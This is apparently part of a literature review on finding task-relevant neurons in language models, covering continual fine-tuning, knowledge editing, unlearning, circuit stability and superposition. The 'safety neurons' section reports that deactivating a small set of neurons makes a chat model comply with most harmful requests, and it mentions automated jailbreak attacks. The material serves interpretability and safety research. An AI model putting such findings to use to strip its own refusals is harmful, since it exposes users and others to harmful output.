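A model that learns several tasks in sequence often gets worse at the earlier ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Leng and Xiong tried to reduce it with neuron-level continuous fine-tuning (NCFT), which trains only the current task's neurons at each stage. A second version, W-NCFT, also weights each earlier task's neurons at inference, according to how similar that task is to the current one. The table shows average accuracy over all tasks after the last stage, for three task orders on each benchmark.

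| Method | Four tasks | Eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Train all parameters in sequence | 47.1 | 34.6 |
| Train one LoRA adapter in sequence | 53.8 | 47.7 |
| NCFT | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| W-NCFT | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| O-LoRA | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| Train a separate model for each task | 77.2 | 84.5 |

NCFT forgets far less than ordinary sequential training. O-LoRA, which keeps each task's low-rank updates at right angles to the earlier ones, did better than both NCFT and W-NCFT with four tasks. With eight tasks, O-LoRA did better than NCFT but was 0.4 points below W-NCFT. That difference is small, and W-NCFT needs a sample of the current task's inputs to compute the similarities. W-NCFT was also still 12.5 points below separate models for each task.

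The experiment has no control that fine-tunes randomly chosen neurons, so it is uncertain how much the choice of neurons matters. Any method that changes different weights for different tasks should reduce forgetting. Random lists of 10 per cent of the neurons overlap very little, so using a different list for each task would already separate most of the weights. Random lists could separate them better than detected lists, which share more neurons when tasks are similar. Comparing random and detected neurons, with learning rates chosen for each set, would show whether detection contributes anything beyond limiting how many weights each task changes.

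### Choosing neurons by how much training changes them

In *Let's Focus on Neuron*, Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) fine-tune the model, compare each neuron's weights before and after, and select the neurons that changed most. They then train only those neurons. They report in their conclusion that this generally outperformed full fine-tuning, and matched or outperformed LoRA for most of the trained-parameter counts they tested.

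This is evidence that training fewer neurons need not reduce performance. But it tells us little about what the neurons did before fine-tuning, because the method selects them by how much they change during training. A neuron that the model already uses well for the task might change little and never be selected. The method also requires a round of ordinary fine-tuning to find the neurons, which offsets some of the computation saved in the second round.

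### Safety neurons

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) look for neurons that help a model refuse harmful requests. They count any row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention blocks. They measure how much removing each neuron changes its layer's output, and keep those whose effect exceeds a threshold on every harmful request in a set. Because this method uses no gradients, it doesn't directly favour neurons with large weight gradients.

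The deactivation test supports the selection. Deactivating the selected neurons, about 0.5 per cent of the total, raised the average success rate of harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat from 4.2 to 87.2 per cent. Deactivating an equal number of random neurons raised it only to 6.0 per cent. Average accuracy on general knowledge and mathematics fell from 36.5 to 34.8 per cent with the selected neurons deactivated, and to 35.6 per cent with random ones deactivated. The selected neurons therefore matter much more for refusing harmful requests than for general knowledge and mathematics.

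Zhao and colleagues then trained only the safety neurons on 50 examples of refusals. They measured the average success rate of harmful requests, both asked directly and disguised by three automated attack methods.

| Model | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after | General ability, before | General ability, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
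| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 70.8 | 4.5 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Llama-2-7B, base model | 98.8 | 5.3 | 29.8 | 31.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, base model | 100.0 | 13.5 | 66.6 | 67.0 |

The results for base models, which have not been trained to refuse, show the limits of the sufficiency test especially well. Llama-2-7B complied with 97 per cent of the direct harmful requests before training and with none afterwards. It can hardly have been using these neurons to refuse before training, so training created the behaviour rather than merely strengthening something the neurons already did.

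General ability has to be measured alongside safety, because a model that produces nonsense also fails to give harmful answers. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B for ten epochs instead of one, both its harmfulness and its general ability fell to zero. The main results don't have this problem, but they lack a control that trains random neurons on the same 50 examples. The comparison method, which trains extra parameters to interrupt harmful outputs, left Llama-2-7B complying with 90.5 per cent of requests. It can't replace that control because the two methods differ in more than which weights they train.

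A further experiment comes closer to testing the choice of neurons. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers limited safety training to the safety neurons that did not also appear important for processing Wikipedia text. Later fine-tuning on school mathematics raised Mistral's rate of harmful answers to 41 per cent, compared with 72 per cent when they had trained all the safety neurons and 79 per cent without safety training. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the figures were 26, 38 and 41 per cent. The choice of neurons seems to affect how well the new behaviour survives later training, even if many different sets could learn it.

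### Editing facts where they are not stored

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether the part of a model that stores a fact is a good place to change it. They worked with whole feed-forward layers of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and used 652 facts that the model knew, such as the city where the Space Needle stands.

They used causal tracing to locate each fact. They added noise to the subject's embeddings so that the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original feed-forward outputs in a few neighbouring layers. They took a larger recovery in the right answer's probability as a sign that those layers carried more information about the fact. They then used ROME, an editing method that changes one layer's outgoing weights, to make the model give a chosen false answer.

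A layer's tracing effect barely predicted how well edits to that layer worked, though it should have if location mattered. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

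ROME's average success was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues found a similar lack of connection between the tracing effect and editing success when they used other measures of success, a second dataset, a second model and a method that located facts by setting activations to zero. They also tried fine-tuning one or five layers, and making other edits, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The tracing effect never explained more than an additional 3.2 per cent of the variance in success.

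Their explanation is that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, because all layers add to the same vector. If a neuron in layer 15 adds 2 to the logit for "Seattle", training a neuron in layer 6 to contribute −2 can cancel this without changing the original neuron.

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing shows where a model carries a fact, which is a separate question from where researchers can best intervene to change it. By the same reasoning, neither success nor failure at fine-tuning would establish whether a gradient score has found the neurons a model uses.

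### Unlearning with a known location

Lee and colleagues planted the knowledge themselves, which ruled out the possibility that causal tracing had failed to find where the facts were stored. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that using another attribution method to define the right location would be circular, because the test would measure only whether the two methods agree.

Their experiment had four steps:

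1. Fine-tune the whole model on 90 per cent of a dataset about fictitious authors.
2. Choose a random 10 per cent of neurons and teach the model the remaining questions by training only their outgoing weights.
3. Make the model unlearn those questions by training the same outgoing weights again.
4. Separately, try to unlearn them from the model in step 2 by training a different random 10 per cent.

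If location matters, step 3 should remove the planted knowledge with less harm to other knowledge when it targets the right neurons than when it targets the wrong ones. The researchers scored each attempt by the area under a curve of forgetting against retention, where higher is better. Across four unlearning methods and two models, the average scores for the right and wrong neurons differed by at most 0.007. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one method scored 0.619 with the right neurons and 0.625 with the wrong ones. The differences on a second measure were also not statistically significant.

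Lee and colleagues considered whether ordinary unlearning was too indirect, because it trains the model only through its final output. They instead trained each set of neurons to reproduce the feed-forward outputs of the model from step 1, which had never seen the planted questions. The wrong neurons did this about as well as the right ones, so removing the planted knowledge did not depend on training the known 10 per cent of neurons that held it.

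In two models trained in the ordinary way, random selection scored higher than three published methods for locating knowledge. It scored 0.529 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 0.491 to 0.525 for the three methods, and 0.582 in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.508 to 0.542. Two of the methods were designed to select other kinds of units, and adapting them may have made them less effective.

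The main limitation is that training knowledge into a fixed set of neurons differs from ordinary training, which changes every parameter, so the results may not apply to knowledge a model learned in pretraining.

The choice of which components to train may also affect outcomes that these scores don't measure. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compares training components found by causal tracing or attribution patching with training feed-forward layers that appear to look up a fact. The reasoning is that a model could stop giving an answer but still store the fact, so a different prompt could bring it out. Training the layers that look up the fact might prevent this. The paper reports that the robustness of both editing and unlearning differed starkly depending on which components were trained. Training two different sets of neurons could therefore change the model's usual answer equally well,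 but the change might hold up better under other questions for one set than for the other.

How much tasks share neurons may also matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares different models while keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed. With all three methods tested, models that represented the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge. A search for neurons can be useful here if it finds some that can be trained without harming other abilities. Researchers would have to measure those abilities after training, because a model can perform well on the trained task whether or not it has lost them.

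## Known answers, repeatability and the neuron as a unit

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which neurons hold a piece of information, so researchers can't check directly whether a gradient score has found them. Researchers can make this check possible by first putting the information into neurons they have chosen. Lee and colleagues planted facts this way to test unlearning, and the same method can test detection.

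### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. Their models had been trained on older text. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of the model and followed these steps:

1. Pick 1 per cent of the feed-forward neurons at random, across all layers.
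2. Train only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model reproduces the sentence from its first token with a loss below 0.05.
3. Score every neuron with a detection method and keep the top 1 per cent in each layer.
4. Calculate the recall, which is the share of the trained neurons that the method found.

They tested five methods. Integrated gradients used one path per layer, from zero to the actual activations. Exact removal switched off one neuron at a time and measured the loss. A third method multiplied a neuron's activation by the length of its outgoing weight vector. The last two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, are pruning methods that learn a mask of one multiplier per neuron. Training keeps the sentence intact while a penalty pushes the multipliers towards zero. Hard Concrete also pushes each multiplier to be close to either 0 or 1.

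The table shows recall in per cent.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Exact removal | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activation size | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

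Integrated gradients found 4 to 20 times as many of the planted neurons as chance would. But each list was as long as the planted set, and roughly 80 to 96 per cent of the neurons on it were wrong. The learned masks found two to seven times as many planted neurons as integrated gradients did.

Errors in the gradient estimate can't be the main reason the gradient method did worse than the masks, because exact removal did about as badly. Chang and colleagues think the masks did better because they are trained to remove many neurons together, while the other methods score each neuron individually.

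Concentrating the sentence in fewer neurons made it easier to find. When the researchers planted it in 0.1 per cent of GPT-2's neurons, about 37, and listed the same number of candidates, integrated gradients found 53.5 per cent of the planted neurons and Hard Concrete 56.4 per cent. In GPT2-XL, where 0.1 per cent is about 307 neurons, integrated gradients found only 13.8 per cent and Hard Concrete 47.5 per cent. The number of neurons doesn't fully explain the drop, since integrated gradients found 29.3 per cent in Pythia 6.9B, which has more neurons than GPT2-XL.

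Low recall may also understate how well the methods work. The test counts only the trained neurons as correct, but the model also needs other neurons to produce the sentence, such as those it uses for any English text. A method that ranks these neurons high is marked wrong. The masks were scored the same way, though, and still found far more of the trained neurons.

The experiment did not include activation times gradient, the score that Leng and Xiong use. That score would probably work poorly here because the loss is saturated. With a loss below 0.05, the model typically gives the right token a probability of more than 95 per cent.

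### Deleting text that a model already knew

Chang and colleagues also tested passages that models had memorised during pretraining, such as poems, licences and contact details. No one knows where a model stores these, so the researchers switched off the neurons each method had found. They measured how many tokens of the passage the model still predicted correctly, and how well it remembered the other passages. The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, with 0.5 per cent of neurons switched off in every layer except the first.

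| Model | Hard Concrete: target passage | Hard Concrete: other passages | Integrated gradients: target passage | Integrated gradients: other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 57.1 | 4.8 | 40.8 | 3.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 53.2 | 10.5 | 30.3 | 2.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 57.7 | 14.7 | 32.3 | 4.9 |

Integrated gradients did the least harm to the other passages, but it also did much less harm to the target than the other methods did. A fair comparison uses lists of neurons that do similar damage to the target. In Pythia 6.9B, switching off the 0.1 per cent of neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy by 29.2 points on the target and 3.8 on the others. That is about as selective as integrated gradients, with a fifth as many neurons. The same comparison slightly favours Hard Concrete in GPT2-XL and clearly favours integrated gradients in Pythia 2.8B.

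In GPT2-XL, removing the neurons for one postal address also harmed the model's memory of other addresses. Removing the neurons for a passage from a poem, Shakespeare or the Bible likewise harmed its memory of other passages in that group. The test can't show whether the method failed to separate the neurons for each passage or the model really stores related passages in shared neurons.

Reciting memorised text differs from performing a task because a task requires the model to handle examples it has never seen, rather than produce one fixed string. A method that finds where a model stores a string could still miss neurons that apply a rule.

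### A gradient score as the first step of a mask

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, describe exactly how gradient scores relate to learned masks. Their method gives each component a trainable score $S_j$, which starts at zero. At each training step, it draws a number *k* at random and turns the scores into weights:

$$\alpha_j = \sigma(S_j + c_k)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant $c_k$ makes the weights add up to *k*. For example, if three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2 and *k* is 1, the weights are about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. The first component then keeps 71 per cent of its own activation and takes the other 29 per cent from a contrasting prompt. Training adjusts the scores so that the model still prefers the original answer. Because *k* keeps changing, the same ranking has to work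 for both short and long lists of components.

At the first step, the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's score is a change in activation times a gradient, as in attribution patching, except that the model runs with the mask on. One step of plain gradient descent, averaged over the possible values of *k*, gives a form of integrated gradients. Later steps recompute the gradients with the new mask, so a component's score comes to depend on which other components the mask keeps, unlike a score computed once on the intact model.

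The method scores highest on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, with 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. But Arora and colleagues point out that this score has no upper limit, so very high values for some circuit sizes can hide poor results for others.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a complete and linear attribution method can fail to beat random guessing when researchers use it to infer how a model would respond to nearby inputs. In a complete method, the scores add up to the total change in output. In a linear method, the scores for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores. Integrated gradients has both properties. The proof means that these properties alone can't guarantee a useful ranking, but it doesn't show that such methods usually fail.

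### Planted tasks

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, built 86 small transformers that each perform a task by a known procedure. They assigned each step of the procedure to an attention head or a whole feed-forward block, then trained the model in two ways:

- They replaced an assigned component's activation with its value on a second input. They trained the model to give the answer that the procedure would give if that step had received the second input.
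- They did the same with a component that had no assigned step, and trained the model to leave its answer unchanged.

The second kind of training is needed because a model can pass the first test while its unassigned components perform part of the computation. Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main models until each passed both tests on every validation example.

They then compared five ways of finding the known circuits. Plain attribution patching did poorly, while the version with integrated gradients came close to ACDC, a slower method that removes connections and measures the effect. Integrated gradients also beat attribution patching on neurons in the earlier benchmark. But learned masks did not always win here, since ACDC clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which learns masks, when the masks selected whole components (p ≈ 0.0004).

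The smallest unit with a known role in these models is a head or a whole feed-forward block, so the test can't show whether a score finds the right neurons within a block. Each model also performs only one task, so the test doesn't require separating one task's neurons from another's.

A more direct test would combine the two designs. Researchers could teach a model a task by training only a random 1 per cent of its neurons, then see whether a detector finds those neurons. The task would have to be one the model can't already do, such as classifying made-up symbols by an arbitrary rule. Otherwise the detector might correctly pick neurons that the model used for the task before training.

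### Whether the same neurons come back

A gradient score involves no randomness of its own, so the same model and examples give the same list of neurons. But researchers choose the examples and their wording, and a different choice may give a different list.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this for edges between components rather than for neurons. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a later year. They repeatedly searched for a circuit with integrated gradients and calculated the average overlap between pairs of the circuits they found.

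They varied the data with the bootstrap, which draws examples from the original dataset with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The last column shows how often a circuit gave a different answer from the full model.

| What changed | Average overlap (%) | Circuit's answer differs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Examples resampled by bootstrap | 56.1 | 44.0 |
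| New datasets | 79.0 | 30.0 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 79.9 | 15.0 |

The first two rows are hard to reconcile. Bootstrap resampling approximates drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the two overlaps should be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with sampling noise while the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the prompts, but new datasets contain sampling noise too. The datasets may have differed in size or variety.

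Small circuits also make the overlap look worse. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the circuits found with different settings had between 3 and 33 edges. Two circuits with seven edges each, five of them shared, have an overlap of only 56 per cent.

Much of the instability comes from differences between inputs. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect across inputs was often about half the mean. For the linear estimate of that effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

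Such variation can easily change which neurons make a list. Suppose neurons D and E have true average scores of 1.00 and 0.98, and each score has a standard deviation of 1 across examples. With 100 examples, each measured average has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, E's measured average is higher than D's about 44 per cent of the time. With 10,000 examples, this falls to about 8 per cent. A list of 35,000 neurons probably has many such near-ties around its cutoff.

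The choice of method can matter even more than the choice of examples. For the task of choosing a later year in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting gave a circuit of 28 edges and another gave one of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 8.6 per cent, yet they differed from the full model about equally often, on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs. Two circuits can therefore share few edges and still match the full model about equally well, so failing to find the same edges again doesn't prove that either circuit is useless.

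Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 80 per cent across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average in their own experiments was well below that. Llama's circuits varied more than GPT-2's, which is a reason to check larger models too.

These figures may not carry over to neurons. Including or dropping one borderline neuron has little effect on a list of thousands, but a longer list also has more borderline neurons. Han and colleagues report that arithmetic problems in different formats use the same neurons, which is indirect evidence that lists can stay much the same after some rewording.

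They also compared how much the neurons for different tasks overlap in each of their six models, and found an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.70 between models. So if one model shares more neurons between addition and subtraction than between addition and agreement, another model usually will too. The correlation does not show that repeating the search in one model with new examples would return the same neurons.

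### A split-half check

Researchers can measure repeatability with the data they already have:

1. Divide the task's examples at random into two halves.
2. Score the neurons on each half separately, with the same method and cutoff.
3. Calculate the overlap between the two lists and compare it with the overlap expected by chance.
4. Repeat with several random divisions.

At a cutoff of 10 per cent, two lists would overlap by about 5 per cent by chance. An overlap of 60 per cent would mean that three-quarters of each list also appears on the other. Near-copies of an example should stay in the same half, because splitting them would make the lists look more repeatable than they are. A list from all the data should be somewhat more stable than one from half of it, since it averages out more noise.

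Above-chance overlap is a low standard, because neurons that score high on any text will appear on both lists. It helps to compare lists from different tasks as well. If the lists from two halves of a sentiment dataset overlap by 60 per cent, but a list from half the sentiment data and one from half the paraphrase data overlap by 55 per cent, most of the neurons that repeat are not specific to sentiment.

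The check also helps to interpret overlaps between tasks. Han and colleagues found a 12.9 per cent overlap between tasks in the same domain. If the top-scoring neurons from two halves of one task's data overlapped by only 15 per cent, 12.9 per cent would be almost as high as the method could detect, and the tasks might use nearly the same neurons. If the neurons from the two halves overlapped by 90 per cent, the tasks would mostly have different top-scoring neurons.

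A repeatable list can still be wrong. In the saturation example, removing neuron P does more damage than removing neuron Q, but the score ranks Q higher, and more data would only make that ranking more consistent.

### When a feature has no neuron of its own

Searching for task neurons makes most sense if individual neurons do distinct jobs. Zhang and colleagues describe superposition as a reason they may not. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across several neurons. A feature is something the network detects in its input, such as praise.

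The table shows how two neurons can represent three features. Gated neurons, like those in Llama-2-7b, can have negative activations.

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1 | 0 |
| French text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer can detect a feature by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that feature's row and adding the results. When the text is French, the row for French gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. The rows for praise and code both give −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero, so the later layer detects only French.

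This works as long as the features rarely occur together. French praise gives activations of 0.5 and 0.87, so the signals for praise and French are each half as strong. If all three features are present, the activations cancel and the network detects none of them.

Neither neuron is specific to French. With neuron 1 switched off, the network can't detect praise at all, and its signals for French and code fall by a quarter. With neuron 2 switched off, it still detects praise but can't distinguish French from code, because both produce the same activations. Two tasks can therefore depend on the same neurons even if they use different features. This makes superposition another possible reason why deactivating one task's neurons harms other tasks, as it did in Song and colleagues' experiment.

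A feature can also be spread across so many neurons that none of them scores high. Suppose 10,000 neurons each add 0.0004 to the logit for the right label, for a total of 4. Another 1,000 neurons have larger effects, but half add 0.01 and half subtract 0.01, so their effects cancel. These 1,000 neurons rank highest by absolute effect, but switching them all off leaves the logit at 4.

Switching off 1,000 of the 10,000 neurons that carry the feature would only lower the logit to 3.6 and the probability of the right label from 98.2 to 97.3 per cent. Removing the whole pattern would lower the logit to zero and the probability to 50 per cent, which is chance. To detect the pattern from single-neuron scores, researchers would have to know which 10,000 small effects to add up.

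### Circuits of a few hundred neurons

Some tasks depend on far fewer neurons than this example might suggest. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* searches for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B using four sets of sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. It scores neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences and tests the circuit on 40 others.

The test has two parts. One keeps the circuit's neurons and sets the others to their mean activations, which should preserve the model's preference for the right verb. The other sets only the circuit's neurons to their means, which should remove that preference. With scores from RelP, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both parts. That is less than 0.05 per cent of the 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The paper counts the same neuron at two token positions as two, so the number of different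 neurons may be lower.

These circuits don't contain everything that agreement requires. The sentences are so similar that the mean activations preserve much of what they have in common, and comparing two prompts can miss neurons that are needed for both. Grammatical number is also a simple distinction that a model uses constantly, while sentiment or summarising may involve many more neurons.

A second experiment follows a chain of reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The search found 257 neurons with high scores, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of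 another state. Scaling changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

Changing the activation of just one neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. This is strong evidence that single neurons can matter, although the researchers chose the neuron for its high score and tested only questions about capitals.

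Sparse circuits do not rule out superposition. In the two-neuron example, the circuit for praise consists of neuron 1 alone, but that neuron also helps represent French and code. In the Dallas experiment, the neuron descriptions generated by another model also suggest imperfect specialisation. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words that end in "un".

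### Neurons compared with learned features

The features of a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations with a larger set of features, are an alternative unit to neurons. In the two-neuron example, a sparse autoencoder with three features could learn one feature for each of the three rows of the table. In the example with 10,000 neurons, it could represent the pattern as a single feature with a score of 4, instead of 10,000 neurons with scores of 0.0004 each.

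Earlier comparisons favoured such features partly because they used the wrong baseline. According to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they compared the features with the numbers in a feed-forward layer's output, each of which mixes the contributions of all the layer's neurons. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

Circuit size also depended on the choice of score. With integrated gradients, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. With RelP, the two were about the same size, and RelP needed one backward pass while integrated gradients used ten. The paper reports similar results for two Gemma 2 models.

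Learned features also have drawbacks. An autoencoder takes extra training and rebuilds the activations imperfectly, leaving an error that no feature accounts for. One concept may split into several features, or one feature may absorb part of another. Researchers who follow a model through its training may have to train new autoencoders along the way. Neurons are part of the model itself and don't have these problems.

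But the comparison covers only one kind of grammatical task, and for Llama it uses one published set of autoencoders. Better autoencoders might find smaller circuits, and a task whose feature is spread across many neurons could favour autoencoders more. Researchers could choose between neurons and features for a given task by finding the smallest set of each whose removal lowers accuracy by the same amount, then comparing how much each removal harms other tasks.
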